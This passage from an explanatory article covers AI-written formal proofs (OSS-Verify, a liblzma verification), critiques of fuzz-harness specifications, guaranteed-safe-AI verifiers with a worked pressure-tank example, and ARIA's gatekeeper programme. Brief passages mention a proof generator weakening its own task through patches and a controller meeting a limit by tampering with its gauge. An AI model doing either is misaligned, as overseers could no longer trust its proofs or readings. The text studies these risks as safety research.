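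A proof for a patched program also doesn't help people who still run the old version. They benefit only if the library's maintainers accept the patch and users install it.

The guarantee has other limits. The models cover only programs that run in a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and that contain all the code they need. Most installed software instead loads shared libraries when it starts. OpenNET adds that real hardware can misbehave in ways the models leave out. Most servers and many personal computers have x86 processors rather than RISC-V ones, so anyone who compiles a proved library for x86 has to trust that compiler again.

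Other researchers are already working on that last gap. On 30 October, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 released what they believe is the first published machine-checked proof about the complete behaviour of an x86 Linux program that includes the standard C library. Leip says x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

Each theorem the project proved is about one harness, which may use only a small part of its library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) is therefore more accurate than Smith's headline that the proofs "verify 123 open source libraries".

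### A proved library that still reads out of bounds

Lim and colleagues, whose group has worked on fuzzing for a decade, base their critique on this difference. They argue that nobody designed fuzz harnesses to be specifications. A harness is meant to feed random bytes to a library efficiently, so it usually makes one fixed sequence of calls.

They illustrate the danger with a small library that they made up, which lets a program read data in pieces. The program opens the data and receives a "handle" h, which records the number of bytes (cap) and how far the program has read (pos, initially 0). In simplified form, the function that reads the next piece is

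```
read(h, buffer, len)
    if h.pos ≥ h.cap:   return 0
    if len > h.cap:     len = h.cap
    copy len bytes, starting at position h.pos, into buffer
    h.pos = h.pos + len
    return len
```

The third line wrongly limits len to the total number of bytes. It should limit len to the number left, h.cap − h.pos.

The library's fuzz harness opens the data, requests 64 bytes in a single read, and closes the handle. On the first read, h.pos is 0, so the number of bytes left equals the total and the mistake makes no difference. If there are fewer than 64 bytes, the function copies all of them; otherwise it copies 64. This is correct for every input, so OSS-Verify could prove that the harness never crashes.

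Suppose another program opens 64 bytes and reads 40 at a time. The first read copies bytes 0 to 39 and sets h.pos to 40. On the second read, 40 is less than 64, so the function neither stops nor reduces len. It copies bytes 40 to 79, but the data ends at byte 63. The last 16 bytes come from whatever is next in memory, which could include a password.

The second program uses the function correctly, since people normally read data in pieces with such a function. The theorem about the harness is also true, though "for every input" is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because the theorem covers every possible content of the data but only one way of using the library.

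Lim and colleagues measured how narrow the real harnesses are for 29 of the 32 OSS-Verify subjects with published proofs. They left out one subject because it is an application, not a library, and two cryptographic libraries with over 2,000 functions each because nobody could properly review a harness of that size. On average, the fuzz harnesses used only 22.1% of the functions that a library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads a common data format, the figure was 6.5%.

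The practical risk may be lower than the percentages imply. Developers tend to aim fuzz tests at functions that handle untrusted data, which attackers can reach most easily, so a proof about those functions is worth more than their share of the total implies. But even 100% coverage doesn't rule out bugs. The made-up library's harness uses all three of its functions, and the library still contains the bug.

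Lim and colleagues also report finding new bugs when they fuzzed the real libraries with broader harnesses. They don't say how many there were or how serious, but the bugs show that the gap is more than theoretical.

Anthropic and Theorem do not seem to have replied publicly. They might well agree with much of the critique, since they explicitly include the harness in their trusted base. The dispute is mainly about whether a fuzz harness deserves that trust, and Lim and colleagues are right on this point. A proof about a fuzz harness is much better than fuzzing with the same harness, but it does not verify the library.

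### A harness for every legal use

They propose fixing this with a "verification harness", which turns its input into a sequence of calls. For the made-up library, it takes two bytes at a time. The first byte determines whether to open, read or close, and the second sets a length. The harness records whether a handle is open and skips any illegal call, such as reading after closing. Otherwise, the harness could crash the program by misusing the library, and the theorem would be false even for a perfect library.

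Because the input now chooses the calls, "for every input" also means "for every sequence of calls the harness can produce". One such sequence opens 64 bytes and reads 40 bytes twice, so the theorem is false. An attempt to prove it should uncover the bug. The new harness has the same form as a fuzz harness, so OSS-Verify can use it without changes.

AI agents write these harnesses. One agent reads the library's code and documentation and collects the rules for using it. A second writes the harness, while a third expresses the rules about order in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences. The rule that a program may read only while a handle is open becomes

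¬read W open ∧ G(close → X(¬read W open))

Here ¬ means "not", G means "always" and X means "from the next call on". "A W B" means A holds until B happens, or forever if B never does. The first half of the formula forbids reading before the first open, and the second forbids reading after a close until the next open. The agents found 234 such rules for the 29 libraries, and a final step makes sure each harness enforces its own rules.

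The new harnesses use 89.3% of the libraries' functions on average. The researchers inspected every harness and did not have to rewrite any. But AI agents now write the specification, which adds a risk that OSS-Verify had avoided. Its fuzz harnesses came from the libraries' own developers, who wrote them before any proofs were planned. If a harness allows an illegal call, someone will probably notice the mistake because the proof will fail, but if it leaves out a legal call, the proof may succeed and nobody will notice the omission.

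The harness that Lim and colleagues print for their example has this second fault. It takes the length of the data from a single byte, so it never opens more than 255 bytes and would miss any bug that needs a larger input, including the kind that only OSS-Verify's proofs caught. It also sets the length of each read to a byte modulo 64, which is at most 63, so it never requests a full 64-byte buffer, the only request that the fuzz harness makes. Both limits are easy to fix, and the example is only an illustration, but it shows that a harness can be 50 lines long, come with a list of the rules it enforces, and still not cover every legal use. For now, it would be sensible to prove both harnesses.

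Verification harnesses will be much harder to prove than fuzz harnesses. With a fuzz harness, the prover can follow a single sequence of calls from a fresh start. A verification harness allows sequences of any length, and each call can change the library's state for the next, so the prover needs an invariant.

The invariant in the example is h.pos ≤ h.cap. It holds after opening, when h.pos is 0. In a corrected version of `read`, len is at most h.cap − h.pos, so h.pos + len is at most h.cap and the invariant still holds after the read. In the faulty version, the second read raises h.pos from 40 to 80 while h.cap is 64, which breaks the invariant and reveals the bug.

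Real libraries need far more complicated invariants, which have to describe structures spread across memory and specify which part of the program is responsible for each buffer. Claude would have to prove these invariants about machine code, where the structure of the original source is hard to recognize. Lim and colleagues have released their 29 harnesses as open challenges rather than proving them. Models have improved quickly at writing proofs, so some of these challenges may be solved soon.

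### People in charge of the specifications

A smaller project from August 2026 kept people in charge of the specifications. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) verified part of liblzma, a widely used compression library. In 2024, an attacker hid a backdoor in liblzma through its build and release process, so a proof about memory errors would not have prevented it.

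For each C function, people wrote or approved a model and a specification. The model is a Rocq program that computes what the function should compute, and the specification connects the model to the C code. Claude agents then wrote the proofs. Each theorem proves that the function makes no memory errors and that, if it returns, its result agrees with the model. Unlike OSS-Verify's theorems, these don't prove that the function always finishes.

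The agents could not change a specification. If an agent concluded that its goal was impossible to prove, it had to stop, explain why, and propose a change for a person to review. In one case, an agent found that an invariant allowed a combination of states that the C program never reaches, with one part of the decoder half prepared while another was about to copy uncompressed data. The agent reported the gap, explained from the source code why the combination couldn't occur, and suggested a stricter invariant. The person responsible checked the reasoning and approved the change. Agents then repaired the proof in nine places that had to establish the new condition.

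This procedure closes the loophole that makes OSS-Verify's patches risky, because the generator can't make its own task easier without a person's agreement. It also requires people to be available whenever an agent gets stuck for a good reason.

The researchers also tested their models before attempting any proofs. They paused the real C program at each call to its main decoding function, recorded what was in memory, and compared the outcome with the model's. These comparisons led to six corrections. A proof attempt might have exposed the same mistakes, but only after a lot of wasted work.

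The agents completed proofs for 27 functions. The largest, `lzma_decode`, has 338 lines of C. Its proof is 183,268 lines long and took 1,595 agent sessions over 70 days. Much of this length comes from repetition. A short piece of code that saves the decoder's state appears 32 times in the function after macro expansion, and the proof has to cover every copy. About 42% of the lines in the main proof files belong to blocks that occur word for word in more than one proof. Line count is therefore a poor measure of how difficult a machine-written proof was.

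The files with the models and specifications contain about 9,000 lines, which is far less than the proofs but several times more than the functions they describe. Checking the specifications therefore takes more reading than checking the C code directly, but it gives much better assurance, because people who read C code regularly miss memory errors.

The proof exposed one defect. When a program calls the decoder with no input, the code adds zero to a null pointer (one that points to nothing) and subtracts one null pointer from another. Both operations are undefined in the version of the C standard that the researchers used. The theorem for `lzma_decode` excludes this case.

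It has other gaps too. The proof tool does not support some features of C, so the researchers rewrote parts of the source, including the main loop of `lzma_decode`. The theorems apply to the rewritten version, and nobody has proved that it behaves the same as the original. The theorems also assume that the functions for allocating and freeing memory work correctly, and they do not cover the code that reads the .xz file format. OSS-Verify does not require rewriting the source, because it works on the compiled program.

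### Comparison with seL4

Before language models, the standard example of the effort such proofs required was seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof took twenty person-years. Lim and colleagues estimate that building the kernel took only about two. About eleven of the twenty person-years went into the proof itself, and the rest went mainly into tools and methods that later projects could reuse.

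| | seL4 (2009) | liblzma (2026) | OSS-Verify (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proofs are about | 8,700 lines of C | 27 C functions | 239 compiled programs |
| What they show | The code does what its specification describes | No memory errors, and any result agrees with a model | The program exits normally on inputs under 64 MB |
| Source of the specification | People | People, with suggestions from agents | Existing fuzz tests |
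| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 257,000 | About 180 million |

The seL4 team produced about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year. At that rate, 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. That figure overstates the labor saved, because people would write much shorter proofs, but nobody would have attempted the project without language models.

The saving for liblzma is harder to judge because Shlyakhtun and colleagues have no comparison with people doing the same work unaided and no record of how many hours they spent on reviews. The 70 days cover only the period in which agents worked on `lzma_decode`.

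The seL4 proof also shows much more about its program than OSS-Verify shows about a typical library. An operating system that ignored every request could avoid crashing, but it would not meet seL4's specification. OSS-Verify's proofs go further in one respect, because their theorems describe the machine code that the modelled processor runs, while the 2009 proof was about the C source and assumed the compiler was correct.

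## The verifier in guaranteed safe AI

The OSS-Verify proofs depend on a mathematical model of a processor, and engineers design processors to follow written rules. An AI system that runs a chemical plant or recommends a medical treatment also affects things that nobody designed to follow such rules. People need a model of what the system's actions do before they can prove that those actions are safe.

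Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use "guaranteed safe AI" as the name for a family of proposals of this kind, including Tegmark and Omohundro's case for proof checking. By their definition, such a system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three parts produce together:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
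- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows how far the AI system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

The specification should reflect the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and overestimate the danger where feasible.

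The word "guaranteed" is used loosely here. The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a proved upper limit on the probability that it fails, or an estimate of that probability, which would become exact only with unlimited computation.

In the formal version, a policy π chooses each action based on everything the system has observed and done so far. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a score between 0 and 1, such as the lowest probability of avoiding an accident. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the result must lie in a permitted range.

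The model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the probabilities. One distribution is enough for a coin known to be fair, but a coin that may be biased needs many, and a cautious guarantee has to hold for all of them.

### A tank that must stay below 10 bar

Suppose gas flows into a closed tank whose pressure must never exceed 10 bar. Once a minute, a controller reads the pressure x and decides how much gas to vent. The world model is

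next x = x + d − u, with 0 ≤ d ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 4

where d is the pressure that incoming gas adds over the minute and u is the pressure that venting removes. The model gives only a range for d, without probabilities. It also assumes that the pressure changes steadily between readings. Venting wastes gas, so a good policy does as little of it as possible.

A language model first proposes to vent nothing below 8 bar and to vent 4 bar's worth otherwise. The verifier rejects this with a counterexample. At 7.9 bar the vent stays shut, 3 bar flows in, and the pressure reaches 10.9. The language model then lowers the threshold to 7, and the proof has two cases:

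- If x is below 7, the next pressure is below 7 + 3 = 10.
- If x is between 7 and 10, the next pressure is at most 10 + 3 − 4 = 9.

So "x is at most 10" is an invariant, and the policy is safe for every sequence of inflows that the model allows. A realistic candidate might be a neural network that forecasts demand. Such a network is much harder to verify, but the proof would have to establish the same thing.

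Gas keeps arriving while the language model looks for a policy, so the plant needs a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend one that can bring the system to a safe state when the main controller is off. For the tank, it could be a simple mechanism that shuts the inlet and opens the vent, which stops production. They also suggest approving a policy for a limited time and watching for signs that the world model is wrong. The plant could then work as follows:

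1. Before each hour, the language model proposes policies for that hour, with proofs.
2. The verifier checks them against the equation and the 10-bar limit.
3. The first policy to pass runs for the hour.
4. If none passes in time, the backup takes over.
5. A monitor compares the readings with the equation, and starts the backup if they disagree.

The proof has to cover the handover to the backup. If the backup takes a minute to start and the vent is shut during that minute, the pressure can rise by another 3 bar, so startup must begin at 7 bar or below. Since the backup may be needed at any time, the main policy has to keep the pressure at or below 7 bar, which means venting from 4 bar upwards. A slow backup therefore wastes gas even when it isn't needed.

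### When the equation does not match the tank

A proof about the tank covers the real tank only as far as the equation is accurate, whereas a proof about a sorting function covers every list because a list is fully defined by its mathematical definition. Suppose the gas supplier installs a stronger pump and the inflow rises to 5 bar a minute. The proof is still valid for a tank with the weaker pump, but under the 7-bar policy the pressure in the real tank can now rise from 6.9 to 11.9 bar.

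A monitor that reads the gauge every second could catch this, because the pressure would rise by half a bar in six seconds and the model allows at most 0.3. The pressure would take about 37 seconds to rise from 6.9 to 10 bar, so a fast backup could still prevent an accident.

The monitor cannot detect a gauge that always reads 1 bar too low, because every change in the reading still agrees with the equation. With such a gauge, the controller starts venting at a true pressure of 8 bar instead of 7, and the pressure can reach almost 11 bar while the gauge shows less than 10.

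Engineers can allow for such errors in the model. Let D be the largest possible inflow per minute and e the largest error in the gauge. A policy that vents 4 bar whenever the reading is at least T is safe if

T + e + D ≤ 10 and D ≤ 4

The first condition covers the minutes when the vent is shut. The second ensures that the open vent can keep up with the inflow. With D = 3 and e = 0.5, the threshold T can be 6.5. The more cautious values D = 4 and e = 1 make the proof more trustworthy, but T has to be 5, so the plant wastes more gas. With the even more cautious D = 5, no policy passes, because the worst-case inflow is more than the vent can remove.

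Another approach is to estimate how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if this happens with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million per minute, the guarantee is 99.994% for an hour but only 59% for a year. The true figure may be much higher, because many errors in a model are harmless. However, ε comes from measurement or judgement, so the percentage is only as reliable as that estimate.

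### Eleven levels of verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of the assurance they provide.

| Level | What the verifier does | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Provides no quantitative guarantee | Nothing |
| 1 | Runs improvised tests | Some evidence from experience |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | Results that others can audit and compare |
| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | Cases that nobody thought of individually |
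| 4 | Chooses new inputs in response to earlier outputs (black-box fuzzing) | An active search for failures |
| 5 | Also uses the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) | Behaviour that is hard to reach from outside |
| 6 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every input | Complete coverage, given unlimited time |
| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6 | The most suspicious cases come first |
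| 8 | Calculates how much it has not yet covered | A usable figure after a limited time |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, possibly zero | A risk that cannot be higher, if the model is right |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to check | Human understanding of the proof |

They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong. In the tank example, the lower levels can miss a fault. Suppose each test simulates one minute, with a starting pressure between 0 and 10 bar and an inflow between 0 and 3, both chosen at random. The 8-bar policy fails in one case in 60, so a hundred tests would miss the fault 19% of the time. A policy with a threshold of 7.1 bar fails in only one case in 6,000, so even a thousand tests would miss its fault 85% of the time. A level 9 verifier would certify neither policy as safe.

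Levels 6 and 7 are weaker than they sound, because a method that would cover everything in unlimited time may have covered very little by the time someone has to decide whether to switch on the plant. The definition of guaranteed safe AI still allows such guarantees, so a system could qualify with a verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues do not consider strong.

At level 9, the proved limit on the probability of failure can be above zero. Suppose the inflow exceeds 3 bar in any given minute with probability at most one in 100,000. The 7-bar policy can fail only if this happens, so the probability of failure over an hour is at most 60 in 100,000, or 0.06%.

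For more complicated systems, the proof can use a function V that gives every state a danger score. It has to meet three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- Whatever the current state, the average of V after the next step is no higher than V is now.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. If V starts at 0.001, a failure probability above 0.1% would make the average value of V rise, violating the third condition. Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. A neural network can propose V, and the verifier only has to check the three conditions, much as it checks an invariant proposed by a language model.

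As Dalrymple and colleagues note, level 10 adds little for formal proofs, because people can rely on a small checker instead.

The world model and the specification have their own scales, so a high level for the verifier doesn't imply a high level for either. The world-model scale starts with no world model and rises through trained simulators that nobody can interpret, models that experts have audited, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics. The top level also has no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The proof about the sorting function comes close to this. For specifications, the top level is a complete description of everything people might want in any situation, which nobody knows how to write. The tank's pressure limit is at level 3 of 7 because it is a hand-written rule for one limited property.

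### When few policies pass

A mathematician who fails to find a proof loses time and money. The tank needs a decision every minute, so a failed search there also affects how the plant runs.

Suppose the system can generate and check 20 candidates before the current certificate expires. If each passes with probability p, independently of the others, all 20 fail with probability (1 − p)²⁰, and the backup takes over:

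| Chance that one candidate passes | Share of hours on the backup |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 36% |
| 0.01 | 82% |
| 0.001 | 98% |

At p = 0.05, the plant is safe but idle more than a third of the time. In practice the failures would probably cluster, since an unusual pattern of demand makes every candidate harder to prove. A clever controller may also be most valuable at those times.

More computing power would allow more attempts. A certificate that covers a shorter period could be easier to prove, but it also leaves less time to find the next one.

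For an operator who is losing money, it is easier to change what the verifier checks. Raising the limit from 10 to 11 bar would be obvious, but lowering the assumed maximum inflow from 3 bar to 2 would attract less attention. With the lower inflow, the rejected 8-bar policy would pass unchanged, because 8 + 2 = 10. The operator could also replace the proof with a set of tests, which would move the verifier from level 9 to level 2.

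Such a change may be justified if, for example, ten years of records show no inflow above 1.5 bar, because the original assumption was then probably too cautious. But the change should be based on the records, not the number of idle hours, and the plant would be safer if the person who approves the assumptions were not also responsible for lost production. The liblzma project had a similar rule: agents could propose changes to a specification but not make them.

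A better backup reduces the temptation. The proof of the 7-bar policy does not expire, so the plant can use that policy whenever nothing better passes, and shut down only if the monitor finds that the equation is wrong. When a search fails, the plant then misses an improvement but does not lose an hour of production. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that much of the "safety tax", the extra cost that gives developers a reason to skip a safety measure, is paid only once, because later systems can reuse good specifications and verification methods.

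Other systems have no simple safe state. Switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so its backup has to steer to the roadside, and proving this safe requires a model of the traffic. An AI system that recommends treatments may have no harmless default, because withholding treatment can be as dangerous as giving the wrong one.

### Whether anyone can build the world model

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says that he likes formal verification and values a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers substantially over-claim. Much of the criticism of guaranteed safe AI concerns the world model, since the guarantee fails if the model leaves out something important.

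Engineers know this limit well. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal methods to check the design of a computer that helped guide the landing. The check could rule out design errors in the computer, but not a torn parachute. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it will never crash, even though the field has attracted enormous investment and such a proof would be very valuable.

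Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow for everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what the pedestrian will do. This is the same method as assuming only that the inflow is between 0 and 3 bar, and it has the same drawback. A car that allowed for every pedestrian suddenly jumping into the road could hardly drive through a town.

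Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it could, accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system's knowledge might be spread across a neural network in a form that nobody can read or use in a proof. The guarantee is also harder to achieve than an attack, since it has to rule out every harmful plan and an attacker needs only one that works.

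Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A regulator can read the claim that the inflow never exceeds 3 bar and ask for evidence. It is easier to overlook the assumptions behind a set of tests, such as the assumption that conditions in use will resemble test conditions. This is a good reason to write world models, though it does not make them accurate.

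### What nobody can measure

Even perfect equations need a starting state. For the tank this is one pressure reading, but for a human body it would be the condition of trillions of cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, a system that screens DNA sequences and allows a laboratory to make only those whose risk is below a set limit. Predicting from physics whether a new virus would make people ill would require simulating the virus inside a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In 2024, a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes of data.

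Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone cannot establish whether a molecule is toxic. They propose inferring the missing facts from data and allowing cautiously for uncertainty.

This can work where a few measurements summarize everything that matters. The pressure of the gas in the tank is enough, so nobody needs to know the position of every molecule. No such summary is known for the danger of a new virus, so a cautious screener would have to reject many harmless sequences. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest machines that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. This narrower guarantee is more realistic because people can write down and check the list of pathogens, but it offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

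A buyer would also need to know that the machine in the laboratory matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty part or hidden modification. That requires inspecting the machine, whereas anyone can recheck a mathematical proof on their own computer. Tamper-proof hardware, which Dalrymple and colleagues favour, would reduce the need for inspection once people trust the manufacturer.

### Defining harm

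"Never harm anyone" is harder to specify than a pressure limit. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing the default. Suppose an AI system tells a patient with an infection to rest, when antibiotics would have cured it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the patient's outcome is 0.4, and with antibiotics it would have been 0.9. The advice was harmless if the default is no medical care, which would also have led to 0.4, but harmful if the default is ordinary medical care, which would have led to 0.9. Doctors, patients and insurers may disagree about which default is right, and a verifier cannot determine which one is.

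People could use a substitute that is easier to measure, but an AI system may satisfy the substitute without achieving the intended purpose. For example, a controller could satisfy a limit on a gauge reading by interfering with the gauge.

It sometimes helps to specify what the whole system must do rather than what each part must do. Nobody can formally define what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but "the car must not hit anything" is much easier to formalize. This works when the harm is physical and visible, but not for a chatbot, whose advice may or may not be harmful depending on what the user does with it.

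### Starting small, with help from AI

Dalrymple and colleagues expect to begin with easier cases. They list targets that would be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail, such as computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

Proponents hope that AI will help build larger world models. Language models could write world models as programs that people can read, suggest specifications, and find cases where two specifications differ. Critics doubt that this help will come in time, since an AI system able to build such models might already be dangerous. Tegmark and Omohundro raised the same worry about their own proposal.

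For proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues propose training an AI system that interacts only with a theorem prover and knows little about the outside world. This precaution can't be used for world models, because an AI system has to learn about viruses or people to describe them.

Since 2024, AI has made proofs far easier to produce. Claude, for example, wrote 180 million lines for OSS-Verify. This removes one obstacle, but it does not show that AI can write an accurate model of a human body or a society. An AI system that writes the world model also becomes part of the trusted base, and people have to read the model or compare it with the world to find any danger it leaves out.

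### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple had a chance to try these ideas as a programme director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government agency that funds ambitious research. When it launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits for a particular task, such as balancing an electricity grid or improving clinical trials.

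The programme also had a political aim. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that successful demonstrations were meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers.

The original plan covered mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. ARIA funded 22 theory projects for the tools part, on languages for writing world models, specifications and proofs. One of them studies supermartingale certificates, the type of proof that uses danger scores. Nine research teams across the UK received funding for applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

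ARIA planned to fund the machine-learning part with a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organization, but cancelled the grant shortly after applications closed in October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. ARIA therefore spent the money on the tools instead.

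ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, on applications in physical systems. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says the plan had allowed for the possibility that dangerous AI would not become openly available, but that it since has. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can use an equally powerful model without it. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

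Neither reason was a failure of the world models, so the change does not prove the critics right. But it removed the planned test of whether a gatekeeper could work in a safety-critical physical system.

The programme now has two parts: an open-source toolkit for AI agents that write formal models and proofs, and applications, starting with cybersecurity. Software is a much easier place to start, because an attacker who works only over a network can only send bits. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, argues that people can in principle describe all the ways such an attacker could get in. It leaves out deceived employees, wrongly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use. It cites an estimate that attacks that need no deception or compromised supplier account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

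One precedent is HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board.

ARIA plans to fund three to six blue teams, each with £2.5–3.5 million, to build security software with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a blue team will spend six weeks building and verifying a component. An independent red team will try to break it in the seventh week, and the blue team will study the results and choose a new target in the eighth. The red team is necessary because, as ARIA acknowledges in its call, the specification may be incomplete, the list of possible attacks may omit some, and the trusted base may fail in use. If few components can be proved in six weeks, the teams can choose an easier target without anyone having to run a plant in the meantime.

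By autumn 2026, the results ARIA had described were mainly theory and models. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some theory projects as closed and others as active. The projects were meant to lead to a joint, dissertation-length definition of the new languages. In the physical applications, a team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses. It was working with companies to build and test them.

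In May, Ammann still described the toolkit and demonstrations as goals. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start on 1 September, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October as the next deadline for blue-team proposals. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann hopes to extend its methods to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.
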